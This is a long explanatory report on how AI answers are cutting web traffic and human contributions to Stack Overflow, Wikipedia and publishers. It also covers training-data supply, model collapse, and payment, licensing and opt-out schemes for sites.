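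The two teams disagree about who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the accounts still asking questions were increasingly old, which suggests that newer users had left. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that first-time posts fell by only 8 percent, compared with about 22 percent for people who had posted between 1 and 100 times before and 15 percent for those who had posted more. Experienced users cut back on answers more than on questions. Losing readers may have discouraged them by reducing the recognition they got for answering, but there were also fewer questions to answer.

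The site's question counts have since collapsed, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

| Period | New questions | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | −78% |

Questions had been falling since their peak in March 2014, well before ChatGPT, but much more slowly. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by November 2025, questions about 30 programming languages were about 80 percent below where the earlier trend would have put them. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* points out that a moderators' strike also disrupted the site in 2023.

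### Were the lost questions worth having?

The loss matters because it seems to include more than questions the site had already answered. Duplicates made up only about 3 percent of posts, according to an estimate that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite. They also found no change in how readers voted on posts after ChatGPT's release, which would be surprising if mainly bad questions had disappeared.

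Easy questions declined fastest. Han and colleagues had a language model sort 54,600 Python programming questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. The labels are approximate, since all four human judges agreed on just 124 of the 324 questions they rated.

The number of advanced questions fell even though their share rose, because the total was shrinking quickly. If the Python shares hold for the whole site, Stack Overflow received about 16,700 advanced questions a month in 2022 (15 percent of about 111,000). It received about 3,300 in September 2025 (54 percent of 6,040) and 1,800 in December (54 percent of 3,314), a fall of 80 to 90 percent from 2022.

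A study by Sharma and Li, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, used data up to 2023 and found that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent, or about 1,670 a month. That gain can't have lasted, because by July 2026 the whole site was receiving fewer than 1,670 questions a month.

When programmers stop posting basic questions, the public loses little if a chatbot can answer them for the next person too. Losing the harder questions matters more, because programmers often answered them by working out something that nobody had written down. Some of that work now happens in chatbot conversations that other people can't read or correct.

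### Wikipedia has fewer readers but more edits

Wikipedia had 8 percent fewer human page views from March to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024 (Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors (404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*). The foundation called the decline in page views a structural shift in its draft plan for 2026–27 (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026).

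The worry about losing volunteers arises because editors usually start as readers. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, writes that someone typically reads an article, notices a mistake, clicks "edit" and eventually becomes a regular. An AI answer removes the first step, reading the article. Henner gives these figures for Wikimedia's projects, of which Wikipedia is the best known.

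| | 2016 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views a year | 194 billion | 177 billion | −9% |
| New accounts a month | 317,000 | 202,000 | −36% |
| Edits | | | +37% |

Page views fell by 9 percent while new accounts fell by 36 percent, so the loss of views explains only a small part of the fall in accounts. New accounts per page view fell by about 30 percent, so readers also became less likely to sign up. The move to phones may be one reason, since they grew from 62 to 74 percent of traffic and editing a long article on a small screen is awkward. Henner doubts that AI is the main cause and thinks it has sped up an older shift away from reading articles, especially among young people.

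The rise in edits means that existing volunteers have so far made up for the missing newcomers. Edits are an imperfect measure of new material, because correcting a comma counts as much as adding a paragraph. When these volunteers stop, too few people may be ready to take over.

Two studies looked for an effect of ChatGPT in its first year or so. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, had the model behind the free version of ChatGPT write encyclopaedia entries on the subjects of 2,206 popular, fairly new Wikipedia articles. They then compared articles that closely resembled the model's version with articles that didn't. The similar articles lost views relative to the dissimilar ones, as expected if people were getting the same information from ChatGPT. Among articles up to six months old, the similar ones also received about seven fewer edits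 a month than the dissimilar ones, but that result is only weakly significant, and the researchers found no clear effect on edits to older articles.

Even the result for views is hard to interpret. Activity on the similar articles hardly changed after ChatGPT's release, and the gap opened mainly because activity on the dissimilar ones rose. ChatGPT may have prevented a comparable rise on the similar articles, or the dissimilar articles may have become more popular for other reasons. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared language editions and found no significant change in the number of editors in most of them. The editions where editing fell were mostly in languages such as Russian and Farsi, whose speakers had no official access to ChatGPT.

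There is therefore good evidence that Wikipedia is losing readers and recruits, but little evidence that AI has reduced how much people write there. Lyu and colleagues note that contributors may react more slowly than readers.

### Cuts, sales and closures

Paid writing depends on visits more directly, because advertisements and commissions help pay wages. Business Insider cut 21 percent of its staff in May 2025, after its search traffic fell by 55 percent in three years. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 because of the "decimation of search traffic", as quoted by UCLA Anderson Review. The German publisher Bauer Media announced it would close a digital subsidiary with 160 jobs, and gave fewer clicks because of AI Overviews as one of three reasons (PPC Land).

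Small sites are less able to absorb a loss of traffic. AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic* describes The Planet D, a travel blog founded in 2008. The blog lost half its traffic in the months after AI Overviews launched and laid off staff. Its traffic then fell by another 90 percent, and it stopped publishing in 2025.

The companies know their own finances, but the timing of their losses doesn't always support blaming AI. AI Overviews launched in May 2024, after two of the three years that Business Insider's figure covers. Charleston Crafted, a home improvement blog, lost 70 percent of its traffic between March and May 2024. Most of that period also came before the launch, and a change Google made to its search ranking that March is a likelier cause. The founder of the music site Stereogum, which lost 70 percent of its advertising revenue in 2025, mostly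 blamed AI Overviews but also said that Facebook and X had been showing fewer links.

These cases also can't show how common closures are, because news outlets are more likely to report on a blog that fails than on one that survives. And a site can lose visits without losing money. People Inc.'s visits from Google fell by 70 percent in two years, yet its digital revenue was still growing slowly, according to AdExchanger.

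### How news publishers responded

Zhao and Berman studied what news publishers did between ChatGPT's release and May 2024. About three quarters of the 30 large news sites in their main sample disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt, a file that lists which programs may collect a site's pages.

Blocking the crawlers seems to have reduced these sites' readership. Using difference-in-differences, Zhao and Berman found that weekly visits fell by about 7 percent within six weeks, compared with sites that did not block the crawlers or did so later. The result was similar but less certain when they counted only human visitors. They suggest that chatbots mentioned the sites less often after the blocking, so fewer people thought of visiting them.

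That explanation is hard to reconcile with the speed of the fall. Blocking a crawler doesn't remove what a model has already learned from a newspaper's articles, and chatbots sent publishers very few visits at the time. Zhao and Berman ruled out several other causes, including other changes to the same file, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. They found no fall among smaller publishers.

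Publishers responded by expanding the interactive parts of their pages, such as buttons and forms, by 68 percent and their advertising and visitor-tracking code by 50 percent. They did not produce more text, and the number of article sections on their pages fell relative to large retail sites, although that result is only weakly significant. These changes are consistent with publishers trying to offer things that a chatbot can't easily copy and to earn more from each remaining visit.

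Advertised jobs for writers and editors fell more slowly than other advertised jobs at the same companies, so their share rose. This suggests that chatbots alone had not yet led large publishers to give up on writers. But job advertisements don't record layoffs, and the study ends before most of the fall in visits from Google, so it can't show what publishers did afterward.

### When does the loop stop?

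If people write less when sites lose visitors, AI systems will have less to draw on for their answers. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) warns that both the web and the AI systems could then collapse. A simple model shows when this would happen.

Let *C* be the amount of new material that people write in a year, set at 100 before AI answers arrive. Visits rise and fall with the amount of material, but AI answers take away a share *s* of them. The next year's material is then

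next year's *C* = *b* + *m* × *C* × (1 − *s*)

Here *b* is the material that people would write even without visitors, because they have other income or another reason to write, and *m* is how much new material visits support. Assume that the quality of AI answers on new subjects rises and falls with *C*, and that AI answers replace 40 percent of visits.

In the first example, 40 of the original 100 units don't depend on visits (*b* = 40, *m* = 0.6). In the second, all 100 do (*b* = 0, *m* = 1). Without AI answers, both would stay at 100.

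| Year | Some writing doesn't need visits | All writing needs visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 76 | 60 |
| 2 | 67 | 36 |
| 3 | 64 | 22 |
| 5 | 63 | 8 |
| Eventually | 62.5 | 0 |

The first example settles because it assumes that 40 units of material are written every year, whatever happens to traffic. The second assumes no such writing, so each year's loss reduces the next year's visits and material keeps falling. Even when material settles, the loss can be large. If only 10 units are independent of visits, material settles at about 22.

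People might also return to websites if AI answers got worse. If the share of visits that AI takes falls in proportion to *C*, the first example settles at about 70 instead of 62.5. The second still runs down, but has about 17 units left after ten years instead of less than 1.

Real businesses shrink less smoothly than this. A newsroom has rent and salaries to pay, so it may close while it still has many readers. Stack Overflow is closer to the second example, because most people who posted questions there had come for an answer. Wikipedia looks more like the first, at least while its regular editors stay.

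### Writing without visitors

The main objection to the pessimistic version is that *b* may be large. Researchers publish to advance their careers, companies to sell things, and many people write because they enjoy it. A dishwasher manufacturer benefits when a chatbot repeats its product page to a shopper, even if the shopper never opens the page. AI also makes writing cheaper. A site that loses 40 percent of its income can publish as much as before if the cost of each article also falls by 40 percent.

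Some of these motives still depend on readers. People who answer questions to build a reputation need others to see the answers, and Henner says Wikipedia's editors are partly motivated by knowing that people read their work.

Stack Overflow is one place to test whether making writing easier brings in new writers. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, sorted users by what they had done in the year before ChatGPT's release. In the year after, people who had mainly asked questions wrote more answers, while people who had mainly answered wrote fewer. The former askers' answers also became more like ChatGPT's, which suggests that some of them were using it to write answers. But the people they answered accepted a smaller share of their answers than before, and the site's total number of posts still fell.

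Higher output doesn't always add to the public record either. *Coding Alone?* found that on GitHub, where programmers share code, the link between how much people produce and how much they join public discussion and review was weakening.

AI makes writing faster and cheaper, which helps most when the writing itself takes most of the time or money. This would increase the amount of text on the web, some of it written by machines, more than the number of new facts. A travel blogger can use AI to write up a hotel in minutes, but still has to pay to stay there.

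## Will there be enough new human writing to train future models?

Developers probably have enough human writing to train models for several more years, because they can keep reusing existing text and are adding other kinds of training data. But old text doesn't cover recent developments, so if people write less for the open web, AI answers about those developments will get worse well before model training suffers.

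### Two uses of the same pages

In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text by training on trillions of words. A page from 2009 about pruning roses is about as useful for this as one from last month, so developers can use decades of accumulated text.

AI search also has to answer questions about recent events, and this second use depends on the flow of new pages. If a council banned a weedkiller in November, the lawn owner can learn about the ban only from a page written since then.

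If the amount of text on the web has been growing by 5 percent a year and people start writing 40 percent less, growth falls to 3 percent a year. After four years, the total is only about 7 percent smaller than it would have been, but the supply of pages about recent events is 40 percent smaller from the start.

### How long will the stock last?

The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the research group Epoch AI. It starts from Google's index, which it puts at 250 billion pages, with an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page. A token, the unit in which models read text, is about 4 bytes, or 0.8 of an English word. These figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. The full calculation, which allows for uncertainty in each figure, gives 510 trillion.

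Villalobos and colleagues then assumed that only 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough to train on, but that training on the same text several times is equivalent to having three to five times as much of it. This adjusted the total to the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens, though Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years of that growth would bring them to about 330 trillion. The forecast's median date for using up the stock was therefore 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The date hardly depends on how much people write from now on. If all new writing had stopped in 2024, developers would run out only about three months sooner than if the stock had kept growing by 5 percent a year.

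In 2022, Epoch expected high-quality text to run out by 2026. According to Fortune (2024), it later chose a later date partly because developers had learned to make better use of the text they had, including by training on it more than once.

Elon Musk has claimed that AI has exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* recounts both claims and disagrees with them. The leading companies don't publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't check directly. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) does report a size for its model's training set: 10.6 trillion tokens, including some synthetic text (written by AI for training). That is less than 4 percent of Epoch's estimated stock, but Mellum2 is not among the largest models.

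Computing power gives another rough check. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token, and an efficient training run uses about 20 tokens per parameter. If *C* is the number of operations and *D* the number of tokens, then *C* = 6 × (*D*/20) × *D*, so

*D* = √(20*C*/6)

A training run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 58 trillion tokens, or a fifth of the stock. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that a run of this size would take at least 200,000 specialized AI training chips. It attributes an earlier pause in the growth of pretraining to a shortage of those chips and to the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models. The supply of chips therefore seems to have limited training more than the supply of text, although developers who train on more tokens than this formula suggests would use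 up the text sooner.

### Sites that turn crawlers away

Developers can't count on using all the text that exists, because many sites now refuse their crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited about 14,000 web domains that supply widely used training collections. In one of these collections, C4, sites holding about 5 percent of the tokens had fully barred AI crawlers within a year. The share was at least 28 percent among C4's most actively maintained sources, which are the most likely to have new pages. Sites holding 45 percent of C4 also restricted crawling in their terms of service.

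Zhao and Berman found that large news sites have gone further. A refusal in robots.txt is a request that a crawler can ignore, and it doesn't delete copies that developers already have. A developer may therefore keep a newspaper's articles from 2022 but lose access to new ones.

A site that opts out of AI training may also lose its place in AI answers. Zhao and Berman's list of crawlers includes Google-Extended, a setting that controls both whether Google trains its Gemini models on a site and whether Gemini can draw on the site when it answers, so a publisher can't use it to refuse only training. Most AI crawling is still for training. *Dream machine* (2026) cites figures from the internet services company Cloudflare showing that training crawlers made up about 74 percent of AI bot activity in 2025, down from about 90 percent.

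### How much of the web is AI-written?

Between a third and a half of new English pages are probably written or edited by AI, but estimates vary with what researchers count.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages from the same archive. Graphite counted only articles and lists, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The highest figure comes from an Ahrefs study of 900,000 new pages, cited in *DeGenTWeb* (2026).

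| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% written or edited by AI |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% written or edited by AI |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% written or substantially edited by AI |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% written or substantially edited by AI |
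| Graphite | New English articles, early 2025 to March 2026 | About half, written mainly by AI |
| Ahrefs | New pages, 2025 | 74% with some AI content |

The 35 percent figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center found such dates on 10 to 15 percent of pages. All these estimates are well below an older forecast by the European police agency Europol that 90 percent of online content would be AI-generated by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

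The 10 and 33 percent figures are hard to reconcile, because both teams ran the same detector, Open Pangram, on English pages from the same archive. Detectors make two kinds of error. They flag some human writing as AI, and they miss some AI writing. If *f* is the share of pages flagged, *a* the share of human pages flagged by mistake, and *s* the share of AI pages caught, then

true share = (*f* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*)

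Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught about 72 percent of fully AI-written English text in tests. In Pew's sample, it falsely flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. Correcting for both error rates with the formula raises Pew's estimate from 10 percent to about 13 percent. For the true share to be 33 percent, the detector would have to catch only 28 percent of AI pages. Pew's team also got similar totals from a more accurate commercial detector.

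Part of the gap may arise because Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. They also used a cut-off that flagged 4.5 percent of English pages from before 2022 as AI-written, so Pew's was probably stricter. They corrected for false alarms, but the gap suggests that their estimate for all pages is much less certain than its range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent implies. Their figures for other languages are even less certain, because the detector caught only 36 percent of AI text in tests on those languages.

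These percentages don't show whether people are writing less. If people still publish 100 articles a week and another 100 are now written by AI, half of new articles are AI-written even though people are writing as much as before. The count also leaves out some human writing, because Common Crawl can't collect pages from sites that block it or require a login.

AI text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6 percent of pages from the most heavily linked sites and 27.5 percent of pages from the least linked. About 6 percent of pages on .edu and .gov sites had it, compared with 29.5 percent on .com sites. Developers can avoid much of it by favoring well-linked sites, but the least linked group includes the sites of small businesses, local organizations and individuals, which often have information nobody else publishes.

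### Models trained on the output of models

Model collapse is the gradual loss of variety and accuracy when each model trains on text written by the one before. Shumailov and colleagues described it in 2023. It happens mainly because rare content drops out of the text by chance and later models can't recover it.

Suppose 100 human-written pages discuss how to get rid of moss, and only one mentions an unusual treatment that works in deep shade.

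1. A first model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new pages, each with a 1 percent chance of mentioning the treatment.
2. The chance that none of the pages mentions it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.
3. If none does, a second model trained only on those pages can't learn about the treatment, and neither can any model after it.
4. If one or two pages do mention it, the second model faces a similar risk when it writes its own 100 pages.

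The chance that the treatment has disappeared is about 53 percent after two rounds and 73 percent after five. The common advice remains, so the pages may still look fine to someone who doesn't know what is missing.

But this example assumes that developers discard the human pages after the first round. If they keep those pages and add the AI pages, at least one page will always mention the treatment, though after five rounds that could be only 1 page in 600.

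Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this reply in 2024, proving in a simple statistical model that errors keep growing when each round of synthetic data replaces the last, but stay below a fixed limit when the data accumulate. When a model estimates an average, for example, each new batch of data adds a chance error. If the batch replaces the earlier data, the full error carries over. If it is added to the earlier data, the *n*th batch is only 1/*n* of the total, so its error moves the estimate by 1/*n* as much and adds 1/*n*² as much to the average squared error.

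| Round | Squared error if new data replace old | Squared error if new data join old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| Eventually | No limit | 1.64 |

The web is closer to the second case, because most pages are still human-written and older archives remain available. But the proof deals with random errors, which partly cancel out. If many models repeat the same false claim about moss, adding their pages to the collection makes the claim more common. Villalobos and colleagues also cite studies in which synthetic data brought diminishing or negative returns.

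Recent results suggest that synthetic text can work well when developers generate it deliberately from good sources. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a fully synthetic training collection generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Models trained on it scored highest for their size on a test of factual accuracy, using 10 to 140 times fewer tokens than the models they were compared with. Every text in the collection starts from an article that people wrote, unlike the text in a chain of models trained on each other's output.

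### What could replace web text?

Licensed archives contain good text, but not much of it. Suppose a newspaper has published 200 articles a day, averaging 800 words, for 50 years. Its archive would contain about 3.7 billion tokens. A thousand such archives would add 3.7 trillion, or about 1 percent of Epoch's estimated stock, and developers may already have copied some of those articles from the web. Licenses are more useful for access to current reporting.

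Private text is much more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each have around a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand was growing so quickly. Doing so would also violate people's privacy on a huge scale, and several rival companies control the data.

Chatbot conversations are one kind of private text that AI companies already have. If ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts in mid-2025 averaged 40 words, users were writing about 46 trillion tokens a year. Much of that text is repetitive, and most users are asking for something rather than providing new information. The most useful messages may be those in which a user reports that a suggested repair failed and explains what worked.

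Paying people to write enough text to replace the whole web would be far too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying for small amounts of specialist text makes more sense.

Synthetic text has no such limit on volume. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024. But synthetic text can only include facts that the model or its sources already contain. When asked about people and things outside the 50,000 Wikipedia articles, one of the models in *It's All Training* declined to answer 67 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a similar model trained on web pages. Declining is better than inventing an answer, but the user still has to look elsewhere.

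Developers can also train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as proving a theorem or writing a program that passes a set of tests. The model tries many solutions, and training reinforces the ones that work. This method, a form of reinforcement learning, lets a model surpass the human examples it started from. AlphaZero, for instance, learned board games by playing against itself. The method helps much less when no program can check the answer, as with the question of whether a hotel is noisy at night.

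### Is scarce text slowing progress yet?

There is no clear sign of a shortage. The best public evidence is a record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each correct token, averaged over all the tokens in the test. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40 percent would have a loss of 0.92. At 47 percent, the loss would be 0.76.

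*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

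OpenAI got past whatever had held it back without a new supply of public text, since the web did not gain several times more human writing in February 2026. The blog post Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which could have looked like evidence of a shortage before 2026.

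The acceleration may partly be catch-up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and much more computing power at once. If so, the recent pace may not last, and a lack of text did not cause the earlier stagnation.

The record is an imperfect test of whether a shortage of human writing slows progress. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have affected the scores. The sample is also all code, and developers can easily make synthetic coding examples and check the answers. A model could get much better at predicting OpenAI's code without learning anything new about rare diseases or the history of a small town. The figures also can't show whether more human writing would have made progress even faster.

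Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of general capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that among open-weight models, which anyone can download, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rises about half as fast as the capability of the best models. Models would therefore probably keep improving, though more slowly, even if a text shortage stopped all progress in pretraining. Loss has also fallen over time for Anthropic's models, according to a curve published in December by its chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan,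 2026).

### What still has to come from people

Models already tend to be weakest on subjects where the web has little material, as *A Stargate for Data* argues. None of the substitutes for new human writing fully solves this problem for very recent events.

New local facts are one example. A bakery has a good reason to publish its opening hours, and a council must announce a road closure. But nobody has to write that the new clinic has a three-month waiting list, and an AI system can't work that out from older pages.

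First-hand reports have to come from people who had the experience, such as taking a medicine or walking a flooded footpath. They may tell a chatbot what it was like, but other people can't find or question their account unless the company publishes it.

Programmers used to post fixes for new software on Stack Overflow, and these may be easier to replace. An AI system can install a new program, reproduce an error and test possible fixes. It can't do this for a fault that appears only on a particular laptop model with a particular printer, unless someone with that equipment describes what happened.

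Gaps in new human writing will probably appear first in subjects that few people write about. Suppose each person who would have written about an event has a 40 percent chance of stopping, independently of the others. If five people would have covered the event, the chance that nobody does is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent, compared with 40 percent if only one person would have. A change to a village bus route might therefore get no coverage even though a national election would still get plenty.

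## Can payment, opt-outs or law make up for the lost visits?

Payments, opt-outs and current rules will probably make up for only a small part of the lost visits by 2029. Licenses bring some large publishers useful money, but several small and midsize sites in a Google test have earned almost nothing. A site that opts out can keep its text out of an AI answer, but the answer usually appears anyway. A law that forced AI companies to pay would help more, and so would a results page that sent more people to the sites it lists.

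### Licenses for the largest sites

Under a license, an AI company pays a publisher to use its text, so part of the publisher's income no longer depends on visits. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. That is at least $50 million a year, or about half a percent of News Corp's annual revenue. The *Journal* put Amazon's 2025 deal with the *New York Times* at $20 million to $25 million a year, or nearly 1 percent of the company's revenue. Reddit received more relative to its size. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay it about $60 million a year, or about 7 percent of Reddit's revenue the year before.

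Google also has a news licensing pilot with about 400 participants. They include the *Washington Post*, CNN, Axios and the *Financial Times*, according to Abu-Fadel.

The owner of a gardening blog is unlikely to get a deal like these. Agarwal and Sen warn that licensing could concentrate money and visibility among already powerful publishers. It could also leave publishers financially dependent on Google, which Agarwal and Sen suggest may be why Reddit has hesitated to renew its license. A license fee can replace advertising income, but it doesn't give a newspaper the chance to turn a visitor into a subscriber.

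Licenses do even less for people who write without pay. For example, Google pays Reddit but doesn't pay a nurse who explains there how she copes with night shifts.

### Google's payments for AI answers

In a separate test, Google pays about 100 publishers based on how much they contribute to its AI answers (The Information, *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*, September 2026). A site earns money when its text significantly shapes an answer in AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini. It earns nothing if Google only uses the page to confirm a fact or links to it after writing the answer, according to the help page quoted in Schwartz (2026), *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*.

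Google's AI payments to publishers vary widely. One early participant earns more than $1 million a year, and another made $50,000 to $60,000 in its first few months. But for several small and midsize sites, the payments came to less than 0.1 percent of advertising revenue. Sites that cover subjects with keen readers and little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*). Participants don't know how Google calculates the amounts, which change from month to month, so a site can't safely rely on them to hire a writer.

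For a rough comparison of 0.1 percent with the loss, suppose a site used to get 100,000 visits a month, a fifth of them from Google, and earned $20 in advertising per thousand visits. The $20 is assumed, but a different figure wouldn't change the share of the loss that the payment covers.

| | Visits | Advertising income |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI Overviews | 100,000 | $2,000 |
| Lost, if Google sends 16 percent fewer visitors | 3,200 | $64 |
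| Remaining | 96,800 | $1,936 |
| Google's payment, at 0.1 percent of remaining income | | $1.94 |

The 16 percent comes from the field experiment. The payment covers 3 percent of the lost income, or about 60 cents for every thousand lost visits, which used to bring in $20. Google would have to pay this site about 33 times as much to make up for the effect of Overviews alone. Since these sites received less than 0.1 percent, the 3 percent figure is a slight overestimate. If the site had relied on Google for half its visits, the payment would cover about 1 percent of the loss.

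### Charging for machine visits

Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, is trying to make AI companies pay when their programs read a page. Automated requests overtook human ones in May 2026 by Cloudflare's count (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*), though many of those requests have nothing to do with AI answers.

The company's Monetization Gateway lets a site set a price for any page or dataset. It uses an open payment protocol called x402 (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). A program requests a page, receives a price, pays, and then gets the page. Payments are made in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, which make very small payments practical.

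Sites can charge for access only if they can also refuse it. Cloudflare therefore planned to block AI training crawlers by default on pages with advertising, starting September 15, 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*).

If a site earns $20 per thousand visits and each machine read replaces one visit, the site needs 2 cents per read to make up the loss. But an AI company can store a page and reuse it. If one stored copy replaces 50 visits, the site needs a dollar for that read. AI companies are also finding ways to avoid unnecessary reads. OpenAI pays for crawler hints that indicate when a page has changed, according to Cloudflare's chief executive, quoted in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026).

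Cloudflare's second scheme, Pay Per Use, charges for each use of a page instead of each download. AI companies report when they have used a publisher's work, and Cloudflare then bills them and pays the publisher (Cloudflare, *Pay Per Use*, 2026). This solves the problem of stored copies, but the publisher has to rely on the AI companies' own counts.

Neither scheme has had time to replace much income. At the start of October, the gateway was in closed beta and Pay Per Use had just entered beta (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*).

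A general price of 2 cents a page also looks unrealistic. If ChatGPT runs about 2.7 billion searches a day, as OpenAI's one-fifth claim implies, and reads five pages for each, OpenAI would pay nearly $100 billion a year. Most of those reads don't replace a human visit, so OpenAI would have little reason to pay that much for them. It might pay 2 cents or more for a page it needs, but if fifty sites explain how to kill moss, it can use the cheapest.

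### What an opt-out can and can't do

Google's setting that lets sites opt out of AI answers is largely due to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which ordered Google on June 3, 2026, to let sites withhold their pages from its AI features. Google said it would extend the controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026).

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) covers training and "grounding", which means using a page to write or check a particular answer. Google may not rank a site lower in its ordinary results for opting out. It must also credit sources clearly and tell publishers how often people see and click their links in AI features. The main deadline was December 3, 2026, but Google has another three months to let sites withhold individual pages, according to the CMA's summary for publishers, *The publisher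 conduct requirement* (2026). A newspaper could then keep its restaurant reviews out of AI answers while leaving its news in.

Google objected that page-level controls would force it to crawl sites constantly. The CMA saw no evidence of that and kept the requirement. But it didn't make Google offer separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because it thought too many options would confuse publishers. Google also doesn't have to remove text its models have already learned from, and it may still use opted-out pages that appear in open datasets.

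Agarwal and Sen mainly object that opting out doesn't bring a site's visits back, because Google can write the answer from other sites. In their experiment, an overview removed about 25 of every 62 clicks to outside sites. Links inside overviews supplied 8 percent of clicks overall. If the same share applies to the remaining 37 clicks, those links account for about 3 of them.

A site that opts out alone loses its share of those 3 clicks and recovers none of the 25 the overview took away. Those visits return only if the overview disappears, which can happen only if the site has something Google can't get elsewhere or enough similar sites opt out together. Each site has a reason to wait for the others to opt out first, and competitors who agree to opt out together may break competition law.

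Publishers told the CMA that they may feel unable to leave Overviews because the feature is so prominent. The CMA replied that the right to leave will put them in a stronger position to negotiate with Google. It also said it would bring forward further measures, if needed, to ensure "a fair exchange of value", so it accepts that the controls may not be enough.

Google has responded by putting more links inside its answers and adding previews of the linked sites (Hutchinson, 2026, *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews*). If better links tripled the 3 clicks to 9, websites would recover 6 of the 25 clicks they lost, or about a quarter. But nobody has shown that better links would have such a large effect.

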